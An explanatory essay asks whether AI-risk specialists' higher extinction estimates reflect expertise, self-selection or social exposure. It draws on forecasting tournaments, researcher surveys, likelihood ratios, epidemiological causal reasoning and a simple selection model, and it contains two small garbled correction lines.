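# Expertise or selection: which patterns in AI risk estimates would tell them apart, and which patterns surveys show

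## The correlation and three explanations for it

People, including AI researchers, disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy humanity or leave it permanently powerless. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives positions from both ends of the range: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. Most people fall somewhere in between, but those who work on AI risk tend to give higher figures than other informed people do.

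Specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other people because they have learned something that others have missed, because people who were already worried chose the work, or because newcomers picked up their colleagues' views. Which explanation is right affects how much weight an outsider should give their estimates. If specialists worry because of what they have found out, their worry is evidence of risk, much as a structural engineer's worry about a bridge is. If they were just as worried before they started, the number of worried specialists mostly reflects who chose to enter the field.

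### Who gives the higher estimates

A person's risk estimate is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disaster. Surveys word the question differently, and the wording can change the answers, so figures from two surveys are rarely directly comparable.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, avoids that problem because both of its groups answered the same question. Participants gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a median of 3% among 29 AI experts, about eight times the median of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

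A superforecaster is someone with a tested record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. A domain expert is someone with specialist knowledge of the subject, though organisers differ over who qualifies. For the tournament, analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later project of the same institute, include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists.

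Neither term means membership of the safety community, the network of researchers, funders, fellowships and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Some AI experts belong to this network, but most do not. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

High concern doesn't seem to go with closeness to AI in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation came well ahead. This is weaker evidence of low risk estimates than it looks, since a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more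 about misinformation. But it does suggest that the concern to be explained is that of people who work on the risk, a much smaller group than those who work on the technology.

The gap is also specific to extreme outcomes. In May and June 2026, participants in the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. So superforecasters are not complacent about AI in general, though in 2022 they doubted that it would kill nearly everyone this century.

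### Four kinds of AI expertise

Whether the specialists know better depends on what they specialise in, and "AI expertise" can mean at least four different things. Some people build AI systems, which gives them a sense of what current methods can do and how quickly they improve. Others study how those systems fail by testing models for errors, probing their defences and looking for behaviour that the developers did not intend. A third group studies catastrophic risk itself, asking whether a far more capable system would seek power, whether people could stop it, and how it could cause a disaster on that scale. The fourth kind of expertise is forecasting. Good forecasters turn patchy evidence into reliable probabilities, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens.

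People with one of these skills don't always have the others. Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas from machine learning and from safety research. All of them had some familiarity with machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Among academics, the share was 70%. The safety researchers knew the safety ideas better and knew somewhat less about the harder machine-learning concepts, but this last comparison rests on about ten people, most of whom came through a single fellowship.

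A risk estimate draws on all four kinds of knowledge, so it is hard to say who the relevant expert is. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities because it treats them as having privileged access to knowledge about the future. The objection is partly right, since years of training neural networks teach a person little about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But it is weaker for someone who has spent those years studying that question, and it leaves open whether anyone else is better placed to estimate the risk.

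Researchers who need a panel have to choose between subject knowledge and a record of accurate prediction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk, because the task was to tell apart 24 technical kinds of risk and generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to do so. The paper acknowledges that the specialists have no record of accurate prediction and that their probabilities may be less reliable. Superforecasters have that record, but Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that it carries over to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to events without precedent. Even on short-range questions, the experts in this tournament did about as well as the superforecasters on the 38 that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential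 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Expertise, selection and exposure

An expertise effect is a change in someone's risk estimate caused by learning things that bear on whether the estimate is correct. For example, a medical student who learns what smoke does to lung tissue and then reads the mortality figures will probably come to see cigarettes as more dangerous, and what changed the student's mind is also evidence for the new view. Expertise can also lower estimates. A student of toxicology may end up less afraid of food additives, and a student of AI could learn that some feared route to disaster is physically impossible.

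A selection effect is a link between work and belief that arises because people who already hold the belief enter the work, stay in it or answer the survey. Clergy believe in God at a far higher rate than the general population, but theological college explains little of the difference, since few atheists apply. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* applied a similar example to AI. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but that doesn't show that most philosophers are. The commenter thought that readers should be equally cautious about surveys of researchers working on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies.

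Selection is easy to see in an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event on AI existential risk gave a median answer in the 40–60% band before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The event itself cannot have caused the difference, since attendees answered beforehand. The organisers attribute it partly to who chose to attend, but they also changed the question slightly, offered bands instead of a free answer, and asked more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI.

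Selection continues after people join. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that the experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more ready to accept arguments for catastrophe. This is a guess, since nobody tested the participants' personalities, but it is consistent with the dropout rates.

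People also choose whether to answer a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its repeated survey of AI researchers acknowledges that members of the safety community are probably keener than others to take part. Some of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. AI Impacts also knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. It thinks both groups are too small to shift the results much.

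An exposure effect is a change in someone's risk estimate caused by the people they spend time with or the material they encounter, whether or not that material is sound. For example, a new employee with no opinion of a rival firm's product may become sure it is bad after a year of hearing colleagues criticize it, without ever having used it. Exposure can overlap with expertise, since someone persuaded by a good paper that a colleague passed on has undergone both. But if a bad paper would have persuaded them just as well, as long as the same colleagues admired it, then the change came from the colleagues' influence rather than the evidence.

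Exposure to other people's views can also come through reading. Tournament participants received a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them around 5%. In the online discussion of the results, one commenter suggested that the experts had stayed close to that number while the superforecasters felt freer to depart from it. If so, the list explains part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

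All of these effects can act on the same person. A student might find the arguments about AI risk more plausible than her classmates do and apply for a safety fellowship because of this. There she learns technical material, some of which supports her worry, and makes friends who share it. Five years later her estimate is 20%. Her initial views, the technical material and her friends all contributed to that figure, but she would have trouble saying how much each did. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's authors, leaves open two explanations for the gap, which could both be true. The superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or the experts may be biased towards overestimating the risks.

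Even a complete history of her estimate would not show whether 20% is right. People who think fires are dangerous may be more likely to become firefighters, but their belief is still true. Selection can even favour the better informed, if the first people to understand a sound argument change careers because of it. They learned before they entered the field, so their learning will appear as selection in a survey that compares insiders with outsiders. Learning doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either, because the true facts a person learns may all happen to support one side of a question. The explanations do affect how much specialists' worry should, by itself, sway someone who has not examined their arguments. If selection accounts for the whole correlation, their worry adds very little evidence beyond the arguments themselves.

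### Selection among the sceptics

All this applies to the low estimates as well as the high ones, as the argument over the tournament's results in July 2023 shows. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TeddyW (2023) argued that everyone should revise their views on AI risk in light of the results, because Philip Tetlock's earlier work had shown that domain experts predict badly and superforecasters much better. Tetlock, a psychologist, pioneered the study of superforecasters and helped to run the tournament.

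Several people replied that the experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and one commenter thought that the median across all AI experts would be lower than the tournament's. Another argued that safety workers' money and status depend on the danger, and that people who overestimate it are more likely to become safety workers.

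In reply, a commenter granted that selection was plausible, since perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% go into safety research. "But this cuts both ways", the commenter added, because forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left to become safety researchers. The remaining forecasters would then be the unworried ones, and their low median would be as much a product of selection as the experts' high one.

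As logic this seems right to me-proof: the same sorting that fills one group with worriers drains them from the other.

(Correction: the sentence above should read "As logic this holds: the same sorting that fills one group with worriers drains them from the other.")

Nobody in the discussion had a count of how many worried superforecasters left forecasting for safety research. Most superforecasters forecast alongside a day job, so a worried one could take up safety research and still enter tournaments. That makes leaving forecasting less likely than leaving a full-time profession, though it does not rule it out.

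(Correction: for "me-style departures" read "departures".)

The argument from incentives can be reversed just as easily. One commenter pointed out that AI developers gain from playing down the danger, since their profits and reputation depend on the public seeing the technology as a benefit. The commenter thought that an explanation that works equally well in reverse explains little without further evidence.

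Sceptical groups influence their members too. Superforecasters predicted other participants' answers better than the experts did, but Hadshar notes that this advantage came from predicting one another's. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Exposure to one another's views could hold their estimates down, just as a safety fellowship could push its members' estimates up.

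Selection could raise or lower the average level of worry among people who build AI. People who think the technology may kill everyone have a good reason not to spend their careers speeding it up, which would leave less worried people in the laboratories. But some worried people join a laboratory because they hope to make its work safer.

The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the ideas of safety research. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, which would be an effect of expertise. Or perhaps they find AI risk far-fetched and so see no reason to read about it.

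## When a pattern favours one explanation over another

A pattern is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Field's finding about the least worried experts doesn't show whether ignorance keeps people calm or people who are already calm don't bother to read about AI risk, because either would produce it.

### The likelihood ratio

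The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pattern if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. After seeing the pattern, a person's odds for the first explanation against the rival should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

A reader might think expertise and selection equally likely to be the main reason AI risk specialists are so worried, and then learn that veterans of the field give higher estimates than newcomers. If this pattern has a probability of 0.8 under expertise and 0.6 under selection, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33, and the probability of expertise rises from 50% to 57%. The increase is small because the pattern is likely under both explanations.

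Finding that veterans were no more worried than newcomers would have been stronger evidence than finding that they were more worried. The probability of that result is 0.2 under expertise and 0.4 under selection, so the probability of expertise would have dropped from 50% to 33%.

Weak patterns can add up, but slowly. A reader who starts at 50% needs eight patterns, each with a ratio of 1.33, to pass 90%, and the patterns must be separate pieces of evidence, not the same fact measured in different ways. A single pattern with a probability of 0.8 under expertise and 0.1 under selection would move the same reader to 89%.

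The philosopher Ian Hacking named the principle the law of likelihood, but he later doubted that a ratio of a given size means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that proper calibration would solve this problem. AI risk estimates present a more basic problem, because nobody knows how often selection produces a given pattern, so the probabilities are guesses. Readers can usually still judge whether a ratio is close to one or far from it.

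When several explanations are true together, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the worry each one accounts for. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) shows why with made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 people each year. Without smoking there would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. Without drinking there would be 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because cases that need both causes are counted in both shares. Likewise, a safety researcher may have arrived at a high estimate only because a worried temperament and a good argument were both present.

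### Three causal structures

The simplest explanation for why people who work on AI risk tend to worry more about it is that what they learn changes their estimates. Someone takes a job on AI risk, learns how the systems fail, and revises their view of the danger.

Alternatively, people's risk estimates may influence which careers they choose. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill warned doctors about this kind of reversal in *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 address on how to tell the causes of an illness from things merely associated with it. If tuberculosis is common in an occupation, the work may spread it, but the people who choose that work may also be more liable to catch it wherever they are, or may already have it when they start. Hill thought the problem particularly worth remembering "with selective factors at work in industry".

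A community can also shape both a person's job and her estimate of the risk. Say a student joins a university club because her friend did. The members persuade her that the risk is 10%, and they also tell her about a fellowship, which she wins. Cases like hers would make jobs and estimates correlate even though neither affected the other. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this structure with Down syndrome, which is more common among later-born children because mothers are older when they have them, and the mother's age affects the chance of the condition. Birth order itself doesn't cause it.

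For Hill, the decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change the outcome, and the explanations predict different results. If knowledge changes the estimate, teaching randomly chosen people about AI risk would change their estimates. If the estimate changes the career, giving randomly chosen people safety jobs would not change their estimates. If a community shapes both career and estimate, people with the same job would give different estimates in different communities.

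Real workplaces mix these structures. *Person-Organization Congruence and the Maintenance of Group-Based Social Hierarchy* (Haley and Sidanius, 2005) reviews research on why people's political attitudes tend to match their place of work. Police officers in Los Angeles, for example, supported social hierarchy more than the city's public defenders did. The review describes five processes: people seek out workplaces that suit them, employers pick people who suit the workplace, rules and colleagues change newcomers' attitudes, people who fit in are rewarded more, and people who don't fit in leave.

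All of these mechanisms except the influence of rules and colleagues can work by sorting people, without changing what anyone believes. Similar sorting could happen in AI safety, where applicants choose fellowships, fellowships choose applicants, and funders decide who can afford to continue.

The choice of sample partly determines which process looks important. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in one of them and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who has only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that it comes from diet. Similarly, a survey of fellows who all read the same syllabus might find that only their earlier views predict their estimates, while a survey of students who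 started out equally worried but read different syllabuses might find that only the reading does.

### Hill's dose gradient

If veterans worry more than newcomers, and newcomers more than outsiders, it is natural to conclude that the work itself raises people's estimates. Epidemiologists reason this way about disease. Hill listed nine features of an association that bear on whether it is causal, including a gradient, which is a steady rise in the disease as the dose increases. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 doctors who didn't smoke, 0.57 per 1,000 who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 per 1,000 who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 per 1,000 who smoked 25 or more.

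Hill thought that a gradient like this added a great deal to the finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often, because it has a simple causal explanation. Any rival explanation would need some other feature of smokers' lives that rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked, and he argued that a feature so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect.

The analogy between smoking and AI risk fails here because expecting a catastrophe leads some people to spend ten years working on AI safety, whereas hardly anyone smokes 25 cigarettes a day because they expect lung cancer.

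Hill said that none of the nine features on his list was conclusive or indispensable. They were meant to help people decide whether there was "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect". He also warned that repeating a study need not expose its flaw. Suppose researchers ask ulcer patients and hernia patients about recent family crises. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital for a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation, so the ulcer patients will report more crises however often researchers repeat the survey. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers that attracts worried researchers will have the same bias every year.

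Rothman and Greenland go further and argue that a gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Down syndrome becomes more common with birth order, but birth order doesn't cause it. The drug DES does cause a vaginal cancer, but the risk rises in a single jump instead of steadily, possibly because every dose that doctors gave was large enough to have the full effect. Learning about AI could also raise worry in a single jump. If one good argument is enough to persuade people fully, those who have studied the subject for a month will worry as much as those who have studied it for a decade.

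Dose patterns are more useful where rival explanations predict different ones. Rothman and Greenland give the example of women who took oestrogen and had a much higher rate of endometrial cancer. Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that the drug was merely exposing the disease, because it caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor, who found the cancer early. Since the bleeding tends to start soon after treatment begins, this theory predicted the highest risk among short-term users. If oestrogen caused the cancer, the risk should have grown with longer use. The association with recent use was the same for short-term and long-term users. That isn't quite the rise the causal theory predicted, but it ruled out early detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of cases.

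### A model with selection and no learning

A gradient in risk estimates shows little by itself. Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2%, the other 100 put it at 20%, and none of them ever learns anything or changes their mind. Of the more worried group, 20% take up safety work, compared with 1% of the less worried group. Ten years later, 60% of the more worried entrants are still in the field, compared with 30% of the less worried entrants.

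| Group | Number at 2% | Number at 20% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 900 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Never enter safety work | 891 | 80 | 3.5% |
| Enter safety work | 9 | 20 | 14.4% |
| Enter, then leave within ten years | 6.3 | 8 | 12.1% |
| Enter and stay ten years | 2.7 | 12 | 16.7% |

The fractions are expected numbers of people. A survey of these groups would show outsiders at about 3.5%, new entrants at about 14% and veterans at about 17%. The figures would rise with experience, a dose-response pattern, even though learning played no part.

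The gradient a survey shows depends on which average it reports. Most entrants and most veterans estimate the risk at 20%, so the median is 20% for both groups, compared with 2% for outsiders. A survey that reported only medians would show a large jump from outsiders to entrants and no difference between entrants and veterans.

The model shows that selection could produce a gradient, but not whether it has. Its figures depend heavily on the assumption that worried researchers are twenty times as likely to enter safety work. If only 5% of them entered, rather than 20%, entrants' average risk estimate would be about 8%.

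Selection can also only sort estimates that people already hold, so no amount of it could raise the average among this group's veterans to 30%. If the veterans of a real field gave higher figures than almost anyone gave before entering, something must have changed their minds.

Haley and Sidanius's review describes a parallel case among police officers. Some of the studies it covers found that officers with more years of service were more authoritarian. This looks like an effect of police work, but the review acknowledges that these studies don't always rule out different kinds of officer leaving at different rates.

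### From dose-response to expertise, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument that a gradient shows an expertise effect runs as follows:

1. People who have worked on AI risk for longer give higher estimates.
2. They also know more about it.
3. They began with the same estimates as the people who have done less of this work.
4. If their estimates have risen since, knowledge raised them and not the company they kept.
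5. Therefore, learning about AI risk raises people's estimates.

The model violates the premise of equal starting points. Its veterans give higher estimates, and they could also know more, since reading the whole literature would leave the figures the same as long as it didn't change their minds. But the whole gap existed before they began the work. On their first day, the veterans averaged 17%, while the researchers who never entered the field averaged 3.5%.

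Someone who wanted to salvage the argument could ask people for an estimate when they enter the field and again years later, including those who have since left. In the model, no individual's answer ever changes, so if real people's answers rise, selection can't be the whole explanation. The argument would still depend heavily on the premise that knowledge caused the rise.

Haley and Sidanius describe a study of 412 Australian police recruits whose training included lessons against racism towards Aboriginal people. The training softened their authoritarian attitudes, but within a year in the field they had become more authoritarian and more ethnocentric than before the training. The recruits did change, but they could have picked up their new attitudes from other officers as easily as from what they found out for themselves.

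Another study in the same review followed students of commerce and of social science for two and a half years. The commerce students became more likely to blame poverty on the poor, for instance on laziness, while the social science students became more likely to blame causes such as a lack of opportunity. Unless the two groups started on opposite sides of the truth, at least one of them moved away from it while learning its subject.

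### Selection can hide learning too

The same arithmetic can make a group look less worried with experience. Imagine that an AI company employs 1,000 people with the same mix of views, 900 who put the risk at 2% and 100 who put it at 20%, but this time the worried people are more likely to leave. After ten years, 60% of the unworried and 30% of the worried remain. The average estimate has fallen from 3.8% to 2.9%, although nobody has changed their own estimate.

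Now suppose that everyone in the company does learn something alarming, which raises each person's estimate by one percentage point over the decade. The average among those who stay is 3.9%, almost the same as at the start. A survey that compared new staff with long-serving staff would find no effect of experience, even though experience had made every employee more worried.

Epidemiologists call a similar problem the healthy worker survivor effect. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains that the workers least susceptible to a harmful exposure stay in the job longest and so accumulate the most exposure. A dangerous substance can then look safer than it is. The bias can even reverse the result, according to *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers*. Offshore workers must renew a medical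 certificate every two years, and some conditions that can disqualify them, such as high blood pressure, may also raise the risk of kidney cancer. The men most likely to develop the cancer may therefore leave early, with the least exposure.

### What each explanation predicts

A gradient in either direction is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Other patterns are stronger evidence, though most distinguish between only some of the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one, and the predictions apply to low estimates as well as high ones.

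| Pattern | If expertise is the main cause | If selection is | If exposure is | Where the predictions overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-response: estimates rise or fall steadily with work or study | Likely, though one jump is possible | Likely, if believers enter and stay more often | Likely, if influence builds up over time | All three |
| Independent agreement: people who trained separately give similar estimates | Likely, if the evidence is clear | Possible, if the same prior belief drew them all in | Unlikely, unless they share sources | Expertise and selection, in part |
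| Stability: people with the same knowledge give similar estimates in every subfield and workplace | Likely | Unlikely, if workplaces attract different people | Unlikely, if workplaces hold different views | Selection and exposure |
| Clustering: estimates go with community even among people with the same knowledge | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Selection and exposure |
| Change within a person: someone's estimate moves after they enter | Likely, after they meet new evidence | Not expected | Likely, towards the views of those around them | Expertise and exposure |
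| Forecasting accuracy: people on one side predict related events better | Likely, for the side that has learned more | Not expected, unless good judges selected themselves | Not expected | Selection and exposure; expertise and informed selection |

Estimates that cluster by community will usually vary between workplaces, so checking for clustering and checking for stability between workplaces test nearly the same thing. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count much of the evidence twice.

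Some of these predictions hold only under conditions that are hard to meet. Experts who trained separately will agree only if the evidence is clear enough to lead them all to similar views, and the evidence about AI catastrophe may not be. If it isn't, wide disagreement among well-informed people would not show that their knowledge is worthless.

### The layperson's problem

Most people who wonder how much to worry about AI can't check the specialists' reasoning. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

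Novices can't usually judge whether an expert's technical premises are true, but they can watch a debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, this is some sign that the first knows more. He adds that a quick and polished manner is a poor guide, because people can be coached in it. AI risk specialists also have an advantage in debate that has little to do with being right, because they have had the argument many times and a sceptic from another field may be having it for the first time.

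Numbers are less help than they seem. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard from the guru, a thousand followers add nothing. More precisely, suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and that Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

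If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is 0.8/0.8, or one, so the agreement adds no support for the claim. Y's agreement can add support if Y reached the belief through separate evidence, or heard X's reasons and looked hard for flaws in them. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the general principle behind Goldman's argument is not always true.

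Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award them check that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they themselves consider basic. A safety fellowship therefore partly reflects the safety community's opinion, just as a machine learning professorship partly reflects the opinion of other professors in the field.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares. A research community might habitually exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and a novice who asked for a second opinion within the field would get the same exaggeration.

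In the discussion of *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one reply to the argument from incentives was that anyone who wanted money or fame had far better careers to choose from than AI safety. The argument and the reply can both be right, because money is a bad explanation of why people went into AI safety, particularly in its early years, but a salary there could still make them slow to change their minds.

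Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. Ordinary people in 2001 couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. This method doesn't work directly for extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast. Novices have to judge forecasters on nearer events, such as how fast AI improves or what accidents it causes, and assume that people who predict those well are also better judges of extinction risk.

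*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve this problem. That seems too pessimistic for cases with good track records, but AI catastrophe is far from such a case.

### Informed selection

People who entered the field because they had judged the arguments well are the hardest to classify. No test that starts at entry can distinguish them from the worried researchers in the model, although their worry is evidence of risk in a way that those researchers' worry is not.

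Goldman's condition for agreement between experts can be adapted here by asking whether an entrant would have stayed away if the argument had been bad. Suppose that 1,000 careful people read the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. If it is sound, 300 of them are convinced and change careers. If it is unsound, most of them notice the flaw and only 50 change careers. A careful reader's decision to enter is then six times as probable if the argument is sound, and learning of one such decision would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 86%. The next 299 decisions would add much less than the first, because all these people read the same text and a subtle mistake could fool many of them at once.

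If 1,000 credulous readers consider the case for AI risk and 300 of them enter the field whether or not the case is sound, their decisions are no evidence that it is sound. But a survey of the field would look the same for them as for careful readers, because every entrant in either group would have been worried from the start. The difference is that more of the careful readers would have turned away if the case had been bad, and a survey of people who entered can't measure that.

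Researchers could test the difference more directly by giving applicants for safety jobs a set of arguments about unfamiliar risks, some containing serious errors, and seeing whether they accepted only the sound ones. They could also check how well people had judged other questions before they became interested in AI. Good results would support the idea that selection had favoured the better informed, although someone can reason well about most subjects and still reason badly about a particular one.

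The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If someone studied the case for catastrophe, found a flaw in it and went back to their old job, their low estimate deserves as much weight as a careful convert's high one, provided that a better case would have convinced them. Someone who never looked at the arguments would have given a low figure however strong those arguments were. A survey that asks outsiders only for a number groups these two people together.

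## Whether estimates rise with experience in machine learning

Experience in machine learning is the easiest kind of AI expertise to measure. Researchers can report how many years they have worked in the field, and anyone can look up how often their work has been cited. Surveys mostly use these two numbers as stand-ins for technical skill, which is harder to measure directly.

If people who understand AI systems deeply can see a danger that others miss, researchers with twenty years' experience should give higher risk estimates than those with five, because they have had more time to see trained systems do things that nobody intended. Experience could also lower estimates, since someone who spent a decade working on robots that could barely open a door may doubt that later robots will overthrow humanity. Either way, if technical knowledge is highly relevant to judging the risk, estimates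 should change as people acquire more of it.

But technical skill may be the wrong kind of knowledge for estimating AI risk, since many of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey knew little about the ideas in safety research. If that is typical, estimates should be about the same at every level of seniority, even if people who study the risk itself have learned something important about it.

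### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey, whose 2022 and 2023 results appear in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 the team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. That rate is normal for a survey of this size, since an earlier analysis of 199 surveys suggested a response rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

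Almost everyone answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 38% of respondents giving at least 10%. Most respondents, 68%, thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

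These answers assume that the machines get built, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge, so they are not quite risk estimates. The team therefore also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions. About half the respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* notes that the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A quarter answered the same question about the next 100 years only, and their median was also 5%.

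The remaining quarter estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves. Still, the change of wording doubled the median, so small differences between groups of researchers deserve little weight.

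The forecasts about timing were even less consistent. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but the matching date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but it was 2% when Zhang and colleagues put the same five outcomes to authors from two of these conferences in 2019. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

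### Estimates by seniority

To see whether senior researchers answered differently, Grace and colleagues calculated the share of each group that gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
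| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field 5 or more years | 54.4% |
| In current field 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| In current field 20 or more years | 48.0% |

The paper concludes that seniority made little difference. That seems right for citations and PhD date, where no group is more than five percentage points from the overall figure. It seems less right for years in the field, where the share falls with each step up in experience and is almost ten points below the overall figure among the most experienced group.

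The groups also overlap, which makes the fall look smaller than it is. Everyone with twenty years' experience is also in the groups with at least five and at least ten. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half had less experience than that, roughly 61% of these newcomers must have given an estimate of at least 5% to produce the overall figure of 57.8%. The gap between newcomers and the longest-serving researchers would then be about 13 points.

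If technical work made people more worried, estimates should rise with experience, and these results don't appear to show that. But the table counts answers of 5% and 50% as the same, so the share it reports would not change if every veteran who now says 5% said 30% instead. A table of average estimates by seniority could show such a difference, and anyone can make one from the anonymised data that Grace and colleagues have published.

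### Why the line is flat or falls

Chance could account for much of the fall. The seniority table doesn't give the size of each group, but in a separate analysis of timing, the four groups based on years in the field had between 36 and 65 people each. If 50 of the respondents had twenty years' experience, the true figure for such researchers could plausibly be between about 34% and 62%, a range that includes the overall average. With 200 people, the range would be about 41% to 55%, and the difference would be harder to attribute to chance. The timing analysis found no significant effect of years in the field or citations on when people expected high-level machine intelligence.

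A real difference could still come from a cohort effect, a difference between people who started at different times that remains as they age, and have nothing to do with experience. Someone who had spent twenty years in the field by 2023 entered it by about 2003, when neural networks were unpopular and hardly anyone at a machine-learning conference discussed extinction. A student who started in 2019 arrived amid rapid progress and a public argument about the dangers. The veteran might also have given a low estimate when they started.

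Age may affect estimates separately from experience, perhaps because older researchers have seen more predictions about AI fail. That would count as an effect of expertise only if those failures are a good guide to present systems. A single survey can't separate age, cohort and experience, because the most experienced people are mostly also the oldest and the earliest to start. If a survey team can't follow the same researchers for years, it could compare the answers of everyone who began a PhD in a given year across successive rounds of the survey.

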